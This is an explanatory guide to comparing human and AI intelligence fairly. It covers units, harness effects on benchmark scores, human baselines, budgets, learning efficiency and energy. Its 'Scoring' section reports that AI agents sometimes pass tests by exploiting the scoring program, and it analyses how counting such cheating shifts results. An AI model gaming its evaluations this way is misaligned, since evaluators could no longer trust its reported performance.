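# How to compare human and AI intelligence fairly

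## What is being compared, and in which units

A comparison of human and artificial intelligence compares what people and a computer system can do on a chosen measure, such as a test score, the time a task takes, its cost, or the amount of work done in a day. The computer system is now usually a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text, and can therefore answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Philosophers and neuroscientists also discuss a computer copy of one particular human brain, which nobody has built yet. Changing the measure often changes which side does better, so it helps to settle what a claim is about before arguing over its number.

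Here are three comparisons between AI and humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a copied brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a living one and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that one company's models will produce more tokens a day than all of humanity, according to Thompson's *Output per frontier AI model* (2026). A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word.

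Bostrom's 10,000 is a serial speed, meaning how fast one mind completes a train of thought. Epoch AI's 7 million is a number of human-equivalent workers, where one worker is the amount of AI activity judged to match a person's working day on tasks the AI can do. Altman's prediction is about total output, so either a million slow machines or a thousand fast ones could make it true.

You can't work out one of these figures from another. Thompson assumes that an ordinary person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day. A mind that thought 10,000 times as fast, and talked and wrote 10,000 times as much, would produce 200 million words a day, or about 270 million tokens. Altman's rough figure for an AI company at the end of 2025 was 10 trillion tokens a day, more than 35,000 times as many.

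### Speed, number and quality

Most such claims can be sorted using the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, where the word means intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any existing system, including human organisations. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. The same division works just as well for machines that are far from superintelligent.

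*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The guide also questions whether the collective form belongs on the list, since adding minds looks like a means of getting faster or better results rather than a separate way of being intelligent. It argues that a single fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, without having to split up the task or spend effort on communication. It considers one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. But a copy of one person, however quick, may keep bringing the same habits to every attempt.

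Bostrom thought that the forms suit different work. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order, while numbers help most when a task splits into parts that people can work on side by side and check separately. Quality would matter for problems that neither speed nor numbers can solve, though he admitted that this notion is unclear because nobody has met a mind above the human range.

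Under this scheme, the 10,000-times claim is about speed and the 7 million figure is about a collective. The token prediction fits none of the three forms, because it gives a volume of text and doesn't measure the text's quality.

### Units for brains

A *neuron* is a nerve cell. A *synapse* is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and a *spike* is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires when its inputs push it past a threshold. Bostrom puts the maximum rate at about 200 spikes a second. The human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons and far more synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or over 4,000 synapses per neuron.

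None of these counts measures intelligence. Elephants do not do algebra, even though Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 257 billion neurons for the elephant, more than two and a half times the human number.

### Units for machines

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and *FLOP/s* is the number of such operations per second. FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour, and confusing them is probably the most common mistake in this subject. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models could do around 10²⁵ FLOP in a day. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives a rate of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

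Companies own several generations and makes of AI chip, so analysts convert them into a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* uses the *H100-equivalent*, which is the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, that would supply the same computing power. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed of an H100 counts as two. The conversion depends on the number format, because chips do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and newer chips support shorter formats than the H100 does. It also ignores memory, which can run out before arithmetic capacity does. Epoch AI's later *Economic impact of AI* starts from memory instead, and finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models (the most capable ones), or billions on efficient open models. These figures count simultaneous agents across the whole industry's chips, so they should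 not be compared with OpenAI's 7 million workers as if both measured the same quantity at different dates.

Even people who use tokens every day can get the conversion to words wrong. A token is about three quarters of a word, but Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* states the ratio backwards, with one word as three quarters of a token, although its arithmetic uses the right ratio. Thompson quotes Altman's figure of 10 trillion tokens a day and then enters 13.3 trillion in the table. Ten trillion words would be 13.3 trillion tokens, so the conversion seems to have been applied to a number that was already in tokens. An error of a third hardly matters to a claim about factors of ten, but it is still worth checking because such errors multiply in a long calculation.

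The larger problem with tokens is that they measure the volume of text, not how much work was accomplished. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports Altman saying that the heaviest user inside OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. That is the length of some 750,000 books at 100,000 words each, but the user did not do the work of 750,000 authors.

### Latency and throughput

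*Latency* is how long one chain of thought takes when each step must wait for the one before. *Throughput* is how much work a machine completes per second across all the tasks it runs at once.

A coach takes fifty people across a city in an hour, and a motorcycle taxi takes one passenger across in twenty minutes. Ignoring return trips, the coach moves fifty people an hour and the motorcycle moves three. The coach therefore has about seventeen times the throughput, but also three times the latency. Adding ten more coaches would increase the throughput further without making anyone's trip shorter.

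Computers that serve language models have a high throughput because they handle many conversations at once. A machine that runs 1,000 conversations at 50 tokens a second each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens a second, but a train of thought 10,000 tokens long still takes 200 seconds on it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates how many tokens per second the world's chips could produce. That figure is also a throughput, so it measures the total supply of tokens, and you can't work out from it how long any one user waits for an answer.

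### Emulation and simulation

The claim about a 10,000-times mind depends on the distinction between simulation and emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, who take their framework from a 2008 paper by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, define a *simulation* as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal workings. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those causal workings at a chosen level of detail. They call an emulation of a particular brain a *whole brain emulation* only if it includes at least 90 per cent of that brain's neurons.

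Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may catch the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

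The definition leaves the "chosen level of detail" open, and nobody yet knows which level is enough: whole cells, parts of cells, or individual molecules. A model can also qualify as an emulation without being a good copy. Zanichelli and colleagues treat *fidelity*, which is how closely the model matches the original in activity and behaviour, as a separate measurement. A headline about a "simulation at the scale of the human brain" may therefore describe a network with the right number of very simple neurons and the wiring of no actual person. We could learn something about computers from such a network, but next to nothing about how fast a human mind could run.

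### Matching the question to the measure

Most disputes over whether an AI "beats" people contain one of four questions, and each has its own measure.

| Question | Measure | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who does this task better? | Quality of the result on the same task, beside a human baseline | Score, or share of tasks done correctly |
| Who does it sooner? | Latency | Seconds or hours from start to finish |
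| Who does it more cheaply? | Cost of a result that meets the standard, failed attempts included | Dollars per finished task |
| Who does more of it in total? | Throughput over a stated period | Finished tasks per day |

The *human baseline* in the top row is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the test given to the AI. The table omits tokens per day because that measure is only a proxy for finished tasks, and sometimes a poor one.

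Whether an AI outperforms a person can depend on the unit of comparison. Epoch AI considers a programming problem that takes a software engineer an hour, at a cost of $50 to $100. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when Epoch made the estimate, would use between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on such a task, at a cost of $1 to $10. If it succeeds, the engineer costs 5 to 100 times as much. If we assume that GPT-5 writes 100 tokens a second, one after another, it finishes in between 17 minutes and 2 hours 47 minutes, so it may be faster or slower than the engineer. Its total output can be far higher, because its owner can run a thousand copies at once. None of these figures measures whether it does the job better.

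### The tempting formula

It is natural to want one figure at the end, and the obvious way to get it is to multiply:

**output = number × speed × hours × quality**

People who write about AI often express its capacity as a number of human workers, at least by implication. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on millions of instances of a model working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, has a leading company able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. That is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed. Each of those can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as an employee who works 40. If the quality of their work matches a person's, the company has the equivalent of 210 million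 full-time staff.

Every factor in that product needs testing. The factor of 50 assumes that the machine produces 500 words a second, which implies a rate of 10 words a second for human thought. Epoch AI assumes about 380 words a minute for people, or a little over 6 a second. At that rate, the same machine is 79 times as fast as a person, and the estimated workforce grows to about 330 million. The machine's longer hours count only if it has work to do overnight that doesn't depend on someone who is asleep.

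A count of AI workers may already account for how fast they work and for how many hours. Epoch AI reached its figure of 7 million by dividing the tokens that a company's models generate in a day by the tokens one person's working day would take. Seven million workers at human pace would give the same figure as 700,000 at ten times that pace. Multiplying the 7 million by ten because AI is fast would therefore count the speed twice.

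Quality is the hardest of the four factors to quantify. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, it isn't obvious what multiplying quality by a particular number would mean. Scoring 80 per cent when another mind scores 40 does not make a mind twice as good. If a system can't do a task at all, its quality on that task is zero, and so is the product of the factors, however many copies the company runs.

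The multiplication could fail even if all four factors are sound. The factors are not independent. A chip that serves more copies at once usually runs each one more slowly, so the highest number of copies from one set-up can't be combined with the highest speed from another. The formula also treats ten people at normal speed as equal to one person at ten times normal speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a single fact on the internet. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one of them would alone. If the job were to process ten thousand separate invoices, the ten people and the fast person would take about the same time.

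## Setting the same conditions for people and machines

Comparing the quality of work by people and machines requires giving both the same test, and the conditions can change the result as much as the participants do. The tester decides who takes part, what instructions and tools they get, how long they have and how to score them. What each side learned before the test also matters, but is much harder to equalise.

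### Choosing the contestants

"Human level" can mean the level of an average adult, an expert or a team. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's programs for playing Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The programs beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against them for four days. The programs won 99.4 per cent of their competitive games, but one human team beat them ten times in a row. They could therefore be called superhuman or not, depending on which of these results is cited.

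The machine's test conditions need the same care, because a language model now usually works inside a *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the task. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

The harness used to test a model can greatly change its score. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. On a single day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses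 long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The comparison that spread used scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent against the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol, whereas the mixed comparison suggests 13 times.

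OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The two settings kept the model's reasoning between steps and summarised old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach, without settings specific to one provider, keeps the comparison fair.

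Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. A common harness is the obvious choice for ranking models against each other. But a person who plays one of these games remembers why they made their last move. To match the conditions of a model whose reasoning disappears after every action, you would have to wipe the person's memory after each move and leave them a notepad. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people play. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, though this comparison doesn't cover time or money.

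The choice of harness also affects scores outside games. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build working AI agents for business tasks, such as checking invoices against contracts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored between 44.7 and 59.1 per cent depending on the harness and its instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 10.1 and 33.3 per cent. Each model got its top score in its own company's harness. With one set of instructions, though, Opus 5 scored 55.7 per cent in the researchers' harness and 51.7 per cent in Anthropic's, using about the same number of tokens, so there is no best harness to use as a neutral standard.

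*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), favours testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, over testing the model alone. This is because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the model alone won't predict how well the full product works for customers. The paper acknowledges that a better harness (the software and tools around the model) would then make the same model count as more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. This hardly matters to an employer deciding what to buy, but a researcher who wants to know what the model itself has learned should hold the harness fixed.

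### Instructions, practice and tools

Cognitive scientists separate *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on one occasion under particular constraints. An exam result can misrepresent what a student knows, for example, if the student was nervous or cheated. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs only because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

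A study of grammar by Andrew Lampinen shows how easily unequal conditions can skew a comparison. English speakers have to match a verb to its subject even when other nouns come between them, as in "The keys that the man near the doors is holding are rusty." This is much harder when several clauses are nested inside each other. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task.

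Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few worked examples, meant to match the training that people had received. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples could have taught the models something new, but the people's training could have done the same for them, so the original comparison is no longer good evidence that people handle nested grammar better. The new result doesn't show that people and models process grammar in the same way.

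Even the format of a question can hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied" by asking them which sentence was better English and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more grammatical knowledge than the answers did. Answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill, which a model can lack even when it handles the grammar itself well.

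Millière and Rathkopf use the term *anthropocentric bias* for judging language models by human standards without good reason. They describe two forms. *Auxiliary oversight* means treating every failure as proof that the ability is missing, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it. *Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a success because the model used a method unlike a human's. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, whether or not people use that method, but one that has only memorised a list of sums will fail on new ones.

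The opposite mistake is to read too much into a success. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, the models' performance collapsed, and a street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets. A human driver who got that many turns right would have coped with a detour. People who perform a task well tend to have the underlying competence, so we assume the same of machines, but that assumption can be wrong.

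Anyone can excuse any failure by blaming the test conditions. To check such an excuse, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the suspected obstacle makes performance worse and whether it is independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. Independence can be hard to establish. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles, such as working out how one string of letters turns into another, when the alphabet was scrambled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. The two sides disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy or merely an obstacle to it.

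"The same conditions" is ambiguous. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Lampinen's result suggests that the conditions should instead be equally demanding for both. Pen and paper may greatly improve a person's arithmetic, and a model may need room to write out its intermediate steps. A sensible procedure is to start with identical conditions and then change one thing at a time on each side. If adding one sentence of explanation changes the machine's score by 30 points, the first score didn't measure what the tester thought it did.

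### Choosing the people

Testers often put far more effort into testing the machine than into testing the people they compare it with. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, who found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, and different questions for people and models. Many studies also gave no measure of uncertainty.

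A small sample of people can leave a comparison with an AI inconclusive. Suppose ten people average 70 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their population's average runs from about 59 to 81, so an AI that scores 78 might be above or below that average. With a thousand people and the same spread, the interval shrinks to between 69 and 71, and the AI is clearly ahead. But a larger sample made up only of graduate students gives no better idea of how everyone else would do.

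Two proposals from 2026 would make "human level" more precise. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would test ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each. A system might, for example, outperform 80 per cent of the sample at reasoning and 30 per cent at social cognition, a difference that a single average would hide.

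Romero and colleagues would use the whole world's population. They give each question a difficulty level based on the share of people who would answer it correctly:

**level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)**

Here B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A test's results then depend less on who took it. For example, if 10 per cent of a university class can answer a question but only 1 per cent of humanity can, the question is still at level 2. The researchers estimate B separately for each ability, so it need not be 10.

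Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions. The researchers have results from school exams and other existing tests, and they ask a language model to estimate how the world's population would have done, given what they know about the people who took part. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from one of its subgroups, and the best versions had low errors. That is encouraging, but nobody can check the estimates for people missing from every sample. Using a language model to help define the human standard for language models is also slightly awkward.

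The right group of people to compare a machine with depends on the claim. Comparing it with all of humanity shows how rare an ability is. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays should compare it with radiologists, because anyone taught to read X-rays can easily do it better than 99 per cent of the world.

### Time, money and attempts

The time limit can determine whether people or AI agents score higher. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, with results from 61 human experts. When each had two hours in total, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents improved quickly at first but gained little from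 extra time, while the experts kept improving.

Those agents were from 2024, so the crossing point should not be applied to current ones. The result still shows why a single time limit is not enough. If METR had tested only at two hours, the agents would have looked far better than the experts, and if it had tested only at 32 hours, they would have looked far worse.

Millière and Rathkopf cite 2025 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write more text before answering. A low score under a tight limit may therefore reflect the limit. Srivastava and colleagues gave each model at most three hours to build an agent, but had to rerun some builds with more time because the models were responding slowly. Response speed depends partly on the hardware and the network, so a limit measured in hours also tests how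 fast the company serves the model. The budgets also differed between harnesses. In its best-scoring setting, Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, used two to three times as many tokens per build as the researchers' harness. Claude Code didn't apply the same limits, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the researchers' harness never reached its token limit.

People and machines can also be compared on equal spending. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for an hour-long programming problem, the $50 paid to an engineer would buy at least five attempts by GPT-5. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 83 per cent of the time. An engineer who succeeds 60 per cent of the time would beat the model on a single attempt but lose to it on equal spending. However, the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify one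 that works. Running a program's tests may cost almost nothing, while checking five legal opinions could cost more than writing one. The extra attempts would also add very little if the model made the same mistake each time.

It is better to report scores at several time limits (ten minutes, an hour and a day) or budgets ($1, $10 and $100) than to report a single score. If people score higher at some limits and machines at others, which is better depends on how much time and money are available.

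### Scoring

METR also measures AI agents by their *time horizon*. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of completing tasks that take people four hours, though the AI itself may finish in ten minutes. Romero and colleagues regard this as more meaningful than a benchmark score because it measures tasks in human work, but they add that the people whose times set the scale are a very specific sample.

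A time horizon depends on what counts as a success, and AI agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting the program that scores it. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it counted cheating. Suppose, for example, that an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It solves 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40.

| How the scorer treats the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | Where the 50 per cent horizon falls |
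|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | Below eight hours |
| Leaves them out | 40 of 80, or 50% | At eight hours |
| As successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | Above eight hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense when measuring how much useful work the agent can do, because a customer would have no use for the result. But this could understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Leaving the runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may have cheated because they were harder. The same rule should apply to people who cheat.

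Scorers also have to decide whether to measure typical or reliable performance. Srivastava and colleagues have each model build the same agent three times and use the lowest score on each test item. If each build had an independent 80 per cent chance of handling an item, all three would handle it only 51 per cent of the time. Using the lowest score is reasonable for a business that needs a system to work every time. But comparing the 51 per cent with a person's average would be unfair, because a person's worst score out of three attempts would also be lower than their average.

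A benchmark's answer key can be wrong, or at least differ from what people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave questions from nine AI benchmarks to 117 people. On average, they agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. For questions about whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

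A model that scored 95 per cent on such a benchmark would score above human level against the answer key, but it might only have learned the habits of whoever wrote the key. Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* performance, which matches people's accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which also shows similar errors and uncertainty. Human-like errors are no advantage in judging whether a proof is correct. The benchmarks they chose cover subjective matters such as morals and humour, so we shouldn't assume 30 per cent disagreement in mathematics.

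### What each side learned before the test

A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so we can reasonably infer that they could learn other difficult things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from built-in rules or millions of practice games. Chollet (2019) starts from this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the first ARC benchmark. He argues that developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that intelligence is better understood as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

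Chollet sets three conditions for a fair comparison of intelligence. Both sides must be able to learn the same range of tasks. The tester must fix a level of skill that both can reach, because efficiency is hard to compare between a system that becomes a master and one that remains a beginner. And both must start with similar *priors*, meaning the knowledge a system has before it begins to learn. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the agreed level. Comparing the highest scores each side can achieve measures skill and doesn't show which is more intelligent.

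Put roughly, a task's contribution to his measure is:

**skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)**

The difficulty term is larger when the test situations differ more from the training situations. Only information relevant to the task counts toward priors and experience, and it counts toward experience only if it is new to the learner. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten lessons, another ninety identical lessons add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needed them.

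Suppose a person and a machine reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, so the top of the fraction is 1 for both. The machine has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.6, so it scores 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The person needed only half as much experience, 0.3. If the person's priors are also 0.2, they score 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If evolution has given them priors of 0.5, they score 1.25, the same as the machine. The result could therefore depend on how much humans inherit, which nobody can measure well enough to put in the formula. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

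### Training text and childhood

The most familiar version of this argument is about language. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 146 million by the age of twenty. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is roughly 77,000 times as many.

That ratio doesn't measure relative intelligence. Much of the training text is repetitive or irrelevant to any given task, and would count for little under Chollet's definition. The model also learned medicine, law and dozens of programming languages, which few twenty-year-olds have done. The child learned from much more than words, including twenty years of seeing, touching and being corrected by other people. A fairer test would choose one skill that is new to both and count the examples each needs to learn it.

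One reason to include evolution in the comparison is that babies do not start from nothing, and the ancestors who shaped their brains had a very long time to learn. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while fifteen trillion tokens of text take up tens of terabytes. Evolution may have supplied very good starting points for learning, but it can't have passed on anything close to that much information through genes.

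If the comparison also counts what it took to produce those starting points, evolution adds an enormous amount, but it should be added to both sides, because the model learned from text written by people, whose brains evolved. It seems more useful to apply the same rule to both, comparing either what each has at the start of a new task or everything that went into producing each.

Having the questions and answers in a model's training text can ruin a test, because the model may be recalling the answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions that no system has seen, and an independent party to check both the tasks and the results. People can also prepare for a known test, but they seldom read every published copy of it.

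### A fair comparison of energy

Energy comparisons also depend on whether training is counted. In early 2026 Sam Altman objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. A person also needs training, he said, which takes about twenty years of life and food. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

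For short questions, the figures support Sam Altman's view that a person uses more energy than the model to produce an answer. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) puts an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain, so a person who spends five minutes on an answer uses about 8.3 watt-hours, or 1.7 if only the brain counts.

Including the energy used in training doesn't necessarily change this. A person running on 100 watts uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in their first twenty years. Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts for 100 days, which is 240,000 megawatt-hours, or nearly 14,000 upbringings. If the model then answers a billion questions a day for a year, its training adds only about 0.66 watt-hours to each. A person who answered twelve questions an hour through a 40-year career would answer about 860,000, and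 their upbringing would add 20 watt-hours to each. With the energy used to answer included, the total per question is 1 watt-hour for the model and about 29 for the person.

AI's energy use compares less favourably with a person's on longer tasks. If a query of 0.34 watt-hours produces about 500 tokens, then the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that Epoch AI assumed for an hour of programming would take 68 to 680 watt-hours. An engineer's body uses 100 watt-hours in that time, including 20 for the brain. The machine could therefore use a little less energy than the engineer's body or many times more. These figures are rough, since newer hardware may use less energy per token and large models may use more. Still, AI can match a person's energy efficiency on a quick question without matching it on a long job.

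Counting all the power a person's body uses toward the task is also a problem. As Canaan and colleagues note, it is hard to separate the power someone uses to play a game from the power they need to stay alive. The engineer would have used most of those 100 watts even without doing the task. Apart from the energy for the office and the computer, a person doing the task adds almost no energy use to the world. People also don't grow up in order to answer questions, so counting the energy used in childhood as training energy is odd for any purpose except matching how the machine's energy is counted.

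### Whether any contest can be completely fair

Even a game with fixed rules leaves all these differences in place. Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a contest between a person and a machine may be unfair:

- **Input:** whether both receive the same information in the same form.
- **Output:** whether they have the same possible actions, speed and precision.
- **Experience:** how much each has played the game, or games like it.
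- **Knowledge:** whether both can use material that others compiled, such as a book of chess openings.
- **Compute:** how much computing power each has, if there is a sensible way to measure it in a brain.
- **Psychology:** whether fear, fatigue or mood can affect both.
- **Common sense:** whether both know, for instance, that dragons are usually dangerous and coins worth collecting.

Removing one difference in conditions often exposes another. OpenAI's Dota 2 programs received the health and attack strength of every visible unit directly, whereas a human would have had to click on each unit in turn. Their reaction time was 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, but commentators still saw them coordinate attacks in ways that looked impossible for humans. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a StarCraft II program that could at first observe the whole map at once, and it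 beat two professional players in private matches. The developers then made it move its view around as a human does. It lost its next match, which was played live, but one match can't establish that the change caused the defeat.

It is also unclear what aids people should be allowed in return. If a chess program can look up openings and try out moves on an internal board, perhaps the human should have a library and a second board. If we keep adding aids, the human ends up with a chess program, and the same software chooses the moves on both sides. If we take aids away from the machine instead, there is no natural place to stop, because everything it does is calculation. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only an artificial system essentially equivalent to a human, body included, could compete on completely fair terms. They also deny that success in any single game could establish human-level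 intelligence.

They are probably right about complete fairness, but most comparisons don't need that much. We don't require complete fairness between people. Spectators call it skill when one player knows more openings or stays calmer under pressure, but Canaan and colleagues observe that the same advantages look unfair in a machine. A firm that wants its invoices checked has no reason to handicap software for never getting tired. The differences matter when someone uses a system's win under particular conditions to support a claim about intelligence in general or about untested conditions.

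A machine's victory under generous conditions can also lead to better evidence. Canaan and colleagues observe that after a system reaches a major benchmark, researchers often try to repeat the result with less human expertise, less practice or slower reactions. If the machine still wins without one of its advantages, that advantage wasn't the explanation, but if it starts to lose, the original victory depended on it.

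### Checklist for a comparison

| Write down before comparing | Sign that something has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The claim: skill at a task, ability to learn, or value to a buyer | A win at one task becomes a claim about intelligence in general |
| The people: who they are, how many, how the tester found them | "Human level" with no group of humans attached |
| The machine: model, version, harness and tools | Two scores from different harnesses appear side by side |
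| Instructions, examples and practice for each side | Only one side had a warm-up |
| Time, money and number of attempts | The best of many attempts on one side faces a single try on the other |
| The scoring rule, including cheating and disputed answers | The winner changes when the rule does, and the report gives only one result |
| Earlier learning, and whether the questions could have been part of it | The highest score serves as evidence of fast learning |
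| What the energy or cost figure includes | Training counts on one side and only the final answer on the other |

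## The thought experiment of a scanned brain run at machine speed

Canaan and colleagues thought a completely fair contest would need a human-equivalent machine, and a whole brain emulation would come close to that. Nobody can make one, and even mapping the connections of a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imagining one is still worthwhile because an emulation would separate the quality of a mind from the speed of its hardware.

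### Running the experiment

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a person the task with a time limit, and record the score.
2. Scan the person's brain and run the copy at ordinary speed. If it doesn't score about the same as the person, the copy is a poor one and the experiment stops.
3. Run the copy k times faster on the AI's hardware, with the same task, tools and time limit.
4. Give the AI the task on that hardware.

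Each run of the copy starts from the original scan, so that it doesn't remember the questions. The number k is the copy's *real-time factor*, the seconds of brain activity it produces per second of clock time.

A scanned copy of a person's brain, run at machine speed, would have the person's mind and the AI's hardware. Suppose the person solves 40 of 100 problems in an hour and the AI solves 70. The difference between the person's score and the copy's is the part of the AI's 30-point lead due to speed. The rest is due to the mind, which here includes everything the AI learned in training.

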